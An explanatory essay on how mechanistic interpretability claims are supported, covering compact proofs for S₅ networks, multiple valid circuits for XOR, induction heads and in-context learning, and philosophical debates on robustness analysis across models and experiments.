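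1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, find a lower limit on the idealized network's margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds every other score.
3. Find an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the difference. The real network must get all of these right.

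A false explanation can't make the program overstate the network's accuracy, but it usually makes the guarantee very weak. The program must also be faster than brute force, which runs the network on all 14,400 pairs and finds its exact accuracy without using an explanation. A faster program gives a shorter proof, so researchers call these compact proofs.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, and the program for the coset account couldn't guarantee an accuracy above 0 percent for any of them. The coset account specifies when the inputs to a neuron cancel, but not how large their total should be otherwise or exactly how the output weights should vary. The program had to use worst-case values for these details, and the possible differences from the idealized network were larger than the margin. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the representation account alone either.

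Wu and colleagues then found that both groups had described real properties of the neurons. Each neuron uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and treats the members of a coset alike, as Stander and colleagues had observed. They proved that weights with both properties must have a specific form, related to a set of points that the representation's matrices permute. For the standard representation, these can be five evenly spaced points.

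Neither earlier account had explained how the neurons work together. In the card example, one neuron assigned the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. Wu and colleagues found that in many networks, the neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final positions use the same five numbers, and every combination has the same total weight. The score of an answer c then depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity when c is correct. The margin is therefore the same for every pair of inputs, and one run of the idealized network is enough to find it.

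The program built on this explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Although the time saved has no practical value, the program was faster only because the explanation correctly described regularities in the weights.

The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one that also uses 4-by-4 matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The other representation needs a set of at least 10 points instead of 5, and so at least 10² = 100 neurons instead of 5² = 25. Across the representations of S₅, how often networks learn each one follows the size of this set rather than the size of the matrices.

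### The networks nobody explained

The new program guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected the weights and found that many of these networks did not match their account. In some, the neurons did not share the same five numbers. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution. In others, some combinations of positions had no neurons.

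All 100 networks still had the two properties that the earlier groups had reported, so those properties are not enough to show how a network gets its answers. The failures also show that networks with the same architecture and task can work differently, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another, even if only their random initial weights differ. A claim about what such networks learn should therefore include how often they learn it, just as a claim about grokking needs a success rate.

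A guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal account into a program takes judgment, and that their coset program may have been too pessimistic. A guarantee near 100 percent is much stronger evidence for an explanation, because the real network has to stay close to one that follows the explanation exactly. But another explanation might do equally well.

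### Eighty-five circuits for one behavior

Evidence underdetermines a theory when an incompatible rival fits the same evidence. Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

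They also tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one input is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activity above 0.2 counts as "on", but AND if the threshold is 0.7. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 536 each.

Starting from an algorithm gave a similar result. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that might represent the intermediate steps of either algorithm, changed their activity, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different assignments of steps to neurons.

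As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, perhaps because the network had fewer spare neurons, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

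These totals probably exaggerate how many fundamentally different explanations there are. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one unnecessary neuron, and a circuit qualifies if it works on its own, whether or not the full network relies on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, requiring researchers to justify each part they leave out. Compact proofs already apply a similar standard, because any weights the explanation ignores can increase the difference from the idealized network. But preferring the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and it's hard to see why a network should use the circuit with the fewest neurons.

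One reply is that researchers don't need a unique explanation if the available ones let them predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. They describe a debate in which critics warned that a popular method could activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent how it works. The method's defenders answered partly that researchers could still use its explanations to predict and control the network's behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network has internal mechanisms for researchers to discover, but they agree that the best explanation depends on what it will be used for. Roughly steering a model requires less precision than guaranteeing that it is safe.

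Being able to predict and control a network's behavior may well be enough when the network is finished and will face only familiar inputs, but it is less satisfactory for explaining training. If weight decay is supposed to favor one circuit over another, it matters which circuits the network has, because two circuits that give the same outputs may need different weight norms and so respond differently to further training.

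### Induction heads and the sudden gain

Early in training, language models suddenly get much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier parts of a text to predict later parts without changing the weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that the models improve because they form circuits called induction heads. They suggested, more tentatively, that these heads do most of the in-context learning in models of any size.

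An attention head is a part of a transformer that lets each token collect information from earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Lena Ortiz" appears in a text and "Lena" appears again later, the head makes "Ortiz" more likely to come next. It relies on another head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head finds the token whose record matches the current token, in this case "Ortiz", and copies it.

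Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew sharply just as induction heads formed. The timing is consistent with induction heads causing the improvement in in-context learning, but some other change could have produced both.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes an experiment on whether induction heads cause the sudden gain in models' ability to use context during training. The experiment changed the architecture so that each head could combine information from a token and the one before it, which made induction heads possible in a single layer. One-layer models, which had not shown the gain before, now did, and larger models showed it earlier. This makes a coincidence in timing very unlikely and so supports the claim that induction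 heads cause the gain. But the intervention isn't clean in Woodward's sense, because easier access to the previous token could also help a model use context in other ways.

When Olsson and colleagues switched off induction heads in trained small models, in-context learning fell greatly. This shows what the heads contribute to a small model after training, but not what caused in-context learning to improve during training. For large models, the researchers had mainly correlations, and they called their overall case preliminary and indirect.

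### Clamping parts of the circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why the change is sudden. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences containing two handwritten characters, each with a label, and a third character to classify. The labels changed randomly from one sequence to the next, so memorizing them didn't help. The network first learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 percent accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose quickly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

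A simple model shows how parts that learn together can cause such a jump. Suppose a network has to make the product of three numbers, x, y and z, equal to 1, and its loss is ½(1 − xyz)². Gradient descent changes x at a rate proportional to

yz(1 − xyz).

If x, y and z all start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01, so the loss barely changes at first. As each number grows, it speeds up the others, and the loss suddenly falls. If y and z are clamped at 1, the rate is 1 − x, and x improves smoothly from the start.

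Singh and colleagues clamped activations throughout training so that some parts of the circuit worked perfectly from the start. When they supplied only the correct attention to the previous token, the network still improved suddenly. When they supplied everything the first layer had to learn, the transition took about 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The network learned to match tokens almost smoothly when they supplied both the first layer and the copying step. It also learned to copy smoothly when they supplied the whole matching process. They concluded that the jump comes from three parts that depend on one another: recording the previous token, finding a match, and copying the result.

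This is stronger evidence about what caused the gain than altering the architecture provides, because each clamp replaced a specific step of the proposed mechanism. The three parts also explained two other delays. Adding more kinds of characters slowed matching but not copying, and more labels slowed copying but not matching. The results come from small networks on an artificial task, so they don't show that the same interaction causes the gain in models trained on ordinary text.

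The networks also contained substitute causes. Switching off any one second-layer head after training lowered accuracy by at most about 1 percentage point because the others compensated, even though the strongest head alone was enough for 98 percent accuracy.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of when induction heads form in a simplified transformer. The time until one emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length should make it take about four times as long. Researchers can test this numerical prediction in other models, but it does not cover how much the heads contribute after they form.

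### Other heads in larger models

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the broader claim on 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that a prompt demonstrates, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find function vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on a task, then inserted it into prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

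Yin and Steinhardt then gave each model ten worked examples of a task and tested it on a new case. Switching off function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy, especially in larger models. Switching off induction heads also reduced accuracy somewhat, but some heads score highly on both measures. When they left the strongest function vector heads on, switching off induction heads in models with more than 1 billion weights reduced accuracy only slightly more than switching off random heads.

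This is good evidence that induction heads are not the main reason large models can learn from worked examples. The role of heads that belong to both groups is less certain, because protecting them as function vector heads also protects whatever induction they perform. But function vector heads with little sign of induction still mattered a great deal.

Induction heads may nevertheless help function vector heads develop. In the seven models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but no heads changed the other way. Switching off induction heads in a finished model can't test whether they were a necessary stage. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing them during training instead, to see whether function vector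 heads still form.

The 2025 results also depend on what counts as in-context learning. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, although this advantage shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues set out to explain a sudden gain in that same measure. The results therefore count against the claim that induction heads do most in-context learning of every kind, but not against the claim that these heads cause the sudden gain.

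## When agreement across varied settings supports a mechanism

Most of the experiments described so far changed the training conditions to see whether an explanation would fail. Researchers also change the conditions hoping that a result will hold, and count it as support when it does. Chughtai and colleagues, for example, found similar evidence for the representation account in networks trained on seven different groups. But testing more groups did little to exclude the coset account, because a network that tracks cosets can produce much of the same evidence. Checking whether a result holds when the means of obtaining it vary is called robustness analysis, and philosophers have argued about its value for decades.

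### Predators, prey and false assumptions

The biologist Richard Levins recommended robustness analysis because ecologists had no exact theory of animal populations, only mathematical models with assumptions they knew to be false. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he proposed studying each problem with several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify the rest differently. If the models give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the simplifications.

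The standard example is a model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed separately in the 1920s. With V prey and P predators, the two populations change at the rates

dV/dt = rV − aVP and dP/dt = abVP − mP,

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a measures how easily predators catch prey, and b measures how many new predators the catch supports. Setting both rates to zero gives the average populations, P = r/a and V = m/(ab). A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so on average it leaves fewer predators and more prey. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle.

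The first model lets prey multiply without limit if there are no predators. The table shows what happens after adding a limit of 500 prey, using invented values (a = 0.01 and b = 0.5, with the pesticide changing r from 1 to 0.8 and m from 0.5 to 0.7).

| Model | Averages before pesticide | Averages after pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on prey | 100 predators, 100 prey | 80 predators, 140 prey |
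| Limit of 500 prey | 80 predators, 100 prey | 58 predators, 140 prey |

The Volterra principle holds in both models. In the first model the populations also rise and fall in regular cycles forever, but even a slight limit on the prey makes these cycles disappear.

### Can false models support a true conclusion?

In 1981, the philosopher William Wimsatt extended Levins's idea to experiments and measurements. If n methods give the same result, and each independently has a probability p of being misleading, the probability that all of them are misleading is pⁿ. Three methods that are each wrong 20 percent of the time would therefore all be wrong only 0.8 percent of the time. But if the methods share a flaw that misleads all of them 5 percent of the time, adding more methods can't reduce the risk below 5 percent. Wimsatt called agreement among methods that share a flaw "illusory robustness."

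Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's models share assumptions by design. If researchers know that at least one model in a set is true, anything that follows from all of them is true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, agreement alone is no reason to believe the result, because it may reflect only the assumptions the models share. Levins replied that he had always intended to use observation, both to guide the choice of the shared assumption and to test the predictions later.

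Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, answered the objection by limiting what agreement is meant to show. Researchers first find a result that several models share, then look for the shared mathematical structure that produces it. They interpret that structure as a claim about real things, and finally look for conditions under which it no longer produces the result. They conclude only that, other things being equal, the result will follow if the structure is present. In the predator example, the structure is that the number of predators depends mostly on the growth rate of the prey, and the number of prey depends mostly on the death rate of the predators.

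To apply the conditional to a real lake, researchers still have to show that the lake has this structure and that nothing else interferes. According to Weisberg, our confidence in the conditional comes from earlier evidence that such equations can describe populations. Agreement among the models helps researchers find the conditional but does not confirm it, so Weisberg concedes much of Orzack and Sober's point. Weisberg also suggests, less cautiously, that if a sufficiently varied set of models all have a structure, real systems probably have it too. But modelers may have put the structure in every model simply because they already believed in it.

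### Models, experiments and measuring methods

Whether mathematical models agree is a matter of logic. Lehtinen (2026) points out in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that deriving a result again from the same assumptions adds no information. A new model helps only if it drops an assumption that the result might have depended on, and even then the result is not evidence about the world until someone connects it to observations.

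Experimenters rarely know everything that affected an experiment's outcome, so even an exact repetition can be informative. Agreement among different experiments can also directly support a causal explanation if they varied the other possible causes.

Agreement among measuring methods mainly supports the existence of whatever they measure. The physicist Jean Perrin argued that atoms exist partly on the grounds that thirteen methods gave similar values for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Biologists saw bag-shaped structures, called mesosomes, in early electron microscope images of bacteria. But mesosomes appeared only with some methods of preparing the sample, so biologists concluded that the preparation had created them. In the information bottleneck dispute, agreement among estimators would have been evidence that compression occurs, but not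 that it helps networks generalize.

Training a small neural network is an experiment on that network, but researchers who use the result to draw conclusions about a large language model are also using the small network as a model of the large one. In that case, agreement among many small networks has the weakness that Orzack and Sober described.

### What makes a new test different

In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water under his microscope. He tried other kinds of pollen and then powdered minerals, and they moved too. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. In 1905, Einstein explained the motion as the effect of invisible molecules in the liquid, and Perrin cited the series of experiments as evidence for this explanation.

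These experiments were far from independent, since many of them used water and similar equipment. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) argues that independence is the wrong requirement. A new test is relevantly different if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier tests did not. The favored explanation should predict the same result again, and the rival should predict that it will disappear. Switching from pollen to minerals was a small change, but it ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause.

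Suppose a researcher finds an effect in a tanh network and thinks it equally likely to come from a proposed mechanism or to be an artifact of tanh. The effect of a new result on these probabilities is

new odds of the mechanism = old odds × P(result if mechanism) / P(result if artifact).

The table shows three ways of repeating the experiment.

| Change | Chance of seeing the effect if mechanism | Chance if artifact | Probability of mechanism if the effect appears | If it doesn't |
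|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | 95% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| New activation function | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| New activation function, with a 50% risk of poor tuning | 45% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Repeating the experiment with new seeds doesn't change the odds between the two explanations, because the effect is equally likely to reappear under both. Switching to ReLU multiplies the odds by nine if the effect appears and divides them by nine if it doesn't. New seeds would help test a different rival explanation, such as that the original result was a fluke. This is a serious possibility when rounding can decide whether a network groks, as in Ootani's experiments.

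In the last row, the altered network has a 50 percent chance, under either explanation, of training too badly to show the effect. Failing to find the effect is therefore much weaker evidence, but finding it is still strong evidence, because the effect remains nine times as likely if the mechanism is real. Poor tuning can also create an effect rather than hide one, as it may have done in some comparisons of Adam and SGD, and in that case a successful replication is suspect too.

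Testing a second new activation function would usually add less evidence for the mechanism than testing the first. An artifact that persisted after the change from tanh to ReLU would probably also persist after a change to GELU, which resembles ReLU. If the effect were 90 percent likely to appear under the mechanism and 80 percent likely under such an artifact, seeing it again would raise the mechanism's probability only from 0.90 to 0.91.

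Ruling out a rival also helps every other explanation that predicts the result. Suppose the mechanism and the artifact each start with a probability of 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 belongs to explanations nobody has thought of. A test that rules out only the artifact raises the mechanism to 0.67 and the unknown explanations to 0.33. Something like this happened with the representation account. Its supporters could not test it against the coset account because nobody had proposed the coset account yet.

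Schupbach's proof that a successful test adds support assumes that the favored explanation makes the new result almost certain. Lehtinen objects that researchers could be this confident only if they already thought the change was irrelevant, and so would learn almost nothing. But the proof assumes only that the result is almost certain if the favored explanation is true, and researchers may be very unsure whether it is. In the example with the new activation function, before the test the effect had only a 50 percent chance of appearing. A result can also add support when neither explanation makes it almost certain. If the effect had a 60 percent chance of appearing under the mechanism and a 40 percent chance under its rival, observing it would still raise the mechanism's probability from 50 to 60 percent.

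### Harris's objection about models

Schupbach meant this account to cover models as well as experiments, and the philosopher Eric Winsberg applied it to climate science. Suppose a climate model implies that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the earth by more than 2°C. The result might be an artifact of how the model represents clouds, which are too small for it to simulate directly. If a second model represents clouds differently and still gives more than 2°C, that explanation seems less likely.

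Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account cannot apply here, because the two models make incompatible assumptions about clouds. The fact that the real climate would warm by more than 2°C does not by itself explain why a computer model gives that answer. The favored explanation must add that both models are sound guides to the question, and not just by luck. Harris considers three things a scientist might believe about the difference between the cloud assumptions:

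1. The difference matters. Then at most one model can be a sound guide except by luck, so the favored explanation is impossible.
2. The difference doesn't matter. Then the models will agree whether they are right or wrong, and no rival predicts disagreement.
3. It might matter. Harris argues that this scientist can't use the account either, because something is missing in both of the previous cases.

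The third step is doubtful. An uncertain scientist can give some probability to the clouds not mattering and both models being sound, and some to the first cloud assumption having produced the result. The models should agree only in the first case, which seems to be what Schupbach requires. But agreement would also support a third possibility, that the clouds don't matter and both models are wrong for some shared reason. Agreement under a second cloud assumption can therefore help rule out the first assumption as the source of the result, but it can't show whether the models are sound or share a flaw.

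Harris also describes a case in which agreement is useful although nobody can explain it in Schupbach's way. A detective knows that exactly one person in a room saw a murder. Suppose there are ten people and five equally likely suspects, the witness tells the truth, and everyone else guesses. If the first five people all name the same suspect, the probability that this suspect is guilty rises from 20 to 60 percent. If all ten do, the suspect is certainly guilty. Similarly, a result shared by many models becomes more credible as it becomes more likely that at least one of them is adequate. This is close to the one case in which Orzack and Sober accepted that agreement guarantees truth. The argument works only if researchers have reason to think that the set includes an adequate model, and often they don't.

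### Indirect support

Lehtinen argues that agreement among models can matter in a different way. Suppose a climate model reproduces the warming already measured and also predicts future warming. The measurements support the prediction only if both results depend on the same parts of the model. If the prediction came from a dubious assumption about clouds that played no part in reproducing the past warming, the model's success with the past would be little reason to trust the prediction.

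Robustness analysis can help to check this. When modelers derive a result without a certain assumption, they learn that the result doesn't need that assumption and become more confident that it depends on the remaining ones. If models still produce both past and future warming when their cloud assumptions change, the warming is more likely to depend on what all the models share, such as the effect of rising carbon dioxide. The temperature record then supports the prediction of future warming more strongly.

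Brian McLoone, Orzack and Sober objected in 2025 to treating a derivation as evidence. Whether a result follows from certain assumptions is a matter of logic, so an ideal reasoner would already know it, and deriving it could not change any probabilities. Lehtinen answers that real modelers don't know all the consequences of their assumptions. This seems right, since otherwise nobody would learn anything from a mathematical proof. But the answer requires giving up part of standard probability theory, and Lehtinen's replacement gives only general rules for when confidence should rise or fall. Lehtinen also accepts that the added support may never be very strong, because a false assumption shared by every model could still produce the result.

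### Small networks that researchers can solve

A small solvable network can refute a general claim about neural networks even if it resembles no practical system. Gning and Dohmatob's model, for example, refuted the claim that grokking always requires weight decay. Using such networks to support a claim about large ones is harder, because the small networks usually share several simplifications.

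Two of the theories described earlier agree that weight decay sets the pace of delayed generalization. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* studies linear models, which cannot learn new features. Solving more linear models with other sizes or data would not show whether this simplification produces the result. The theorem of Boursier and colleagues is a better test because it also covers models that learn their own features, such as the one that filled in a table of numbers. Since the theorem agrees with the linear result, fixed features are less likely to explain it.

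But both theories also simplify training so that only weight decay still moves the network toward a general solution once it has fitted its training examples. We would therefore expect weight decay to determine how fast it gets there. This simplification doesn't hold in Gning and Dohmatob's main model or in Kumar and colleagues' network, and both can grok without weight decay.

Together these results suggest a conditional like Weisberg's: other things being equal, weight decay sets the delay if the training error stops pushing the network toward the general solution before the network generalizes. To apply this conditional to a large transformer, researchers would have to compare how the training error and weight decay affect its weights during the plateau. Finding more linear models that agree would not help them make that comparison.

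The way researchers choose small networks can also guarantee agreement. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, describe how Weisberg and a colleague tested the Volterra principle with simulations of individual animals. On one reading, Weisberg and his colleague kept a more sophisticated simulation over another because it showed the principle and the other didn't. This is a reasonable way to develop a simulation, but the simulation's agreement with the principle is then no evidence for it. Similarly, if theorists adjust small networks until they grok, it is uninformative that all their published networks grok.

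Lehtinen's idea of indirect support also helps in judging the parabola model of training. The model correctly gives 2/η as the sharpness near which real networks tend to hover. But its prediction that training will diverge above this limit often fails, because it relies on the simplifying assumption that curvature is constant. The success of the first prediction therefore gave little support to the second.

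### Learning from a result's limits

If a result survives a change, the changed feature was not needed, but any of the features left alone could still be producing the result. Researchers can show that a feature makes a difference by changing only that feature and finding that the result disappears. Climate scientists do this with control runs that leave out the rise in carbon dioxide. These runs typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1°C, which is evidence that the models' success depends on carbon dioxide and not just on their other assumptions.

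A failure to reproduce a result in a new setting can also show that the result is less general than it seemed. In 2010, Kevin Zollman published a model in which communities of scientists sometimes did better when their members shared less information. Several models of a different kind gave similar results, but a 2018 model based on how scientists argue did not. Its developers traced the difference to assumptions that the earlier models lacked. Houkes and colleagues point out that this helped specify which kinds of research the earlier results apply to.

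Similarly, finding the batch size at which Adam overtakes SGD is more informative than finding another network in which Adam outperforms it. The crossover is a more precise result for a proposed mechanism to explain, and researchers can check whether it moves as the mechanism predicts.

When a result fails to hold in a new setting, the failure is much less informative if many things changed at once. The philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin made this criticism of comparisons between climate models, which differ in so many ways that researchers can't tell which difference matters. A two-layer network trained on modular addition and a language model trained on web text also differ in size, data, optimizer and much else, so a result that holds in the first but not the second has no obvious explanation. Researchers can learn more by changing the small network one feature at a time until the result disappears,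 then undoing the last change to check that the result returns.
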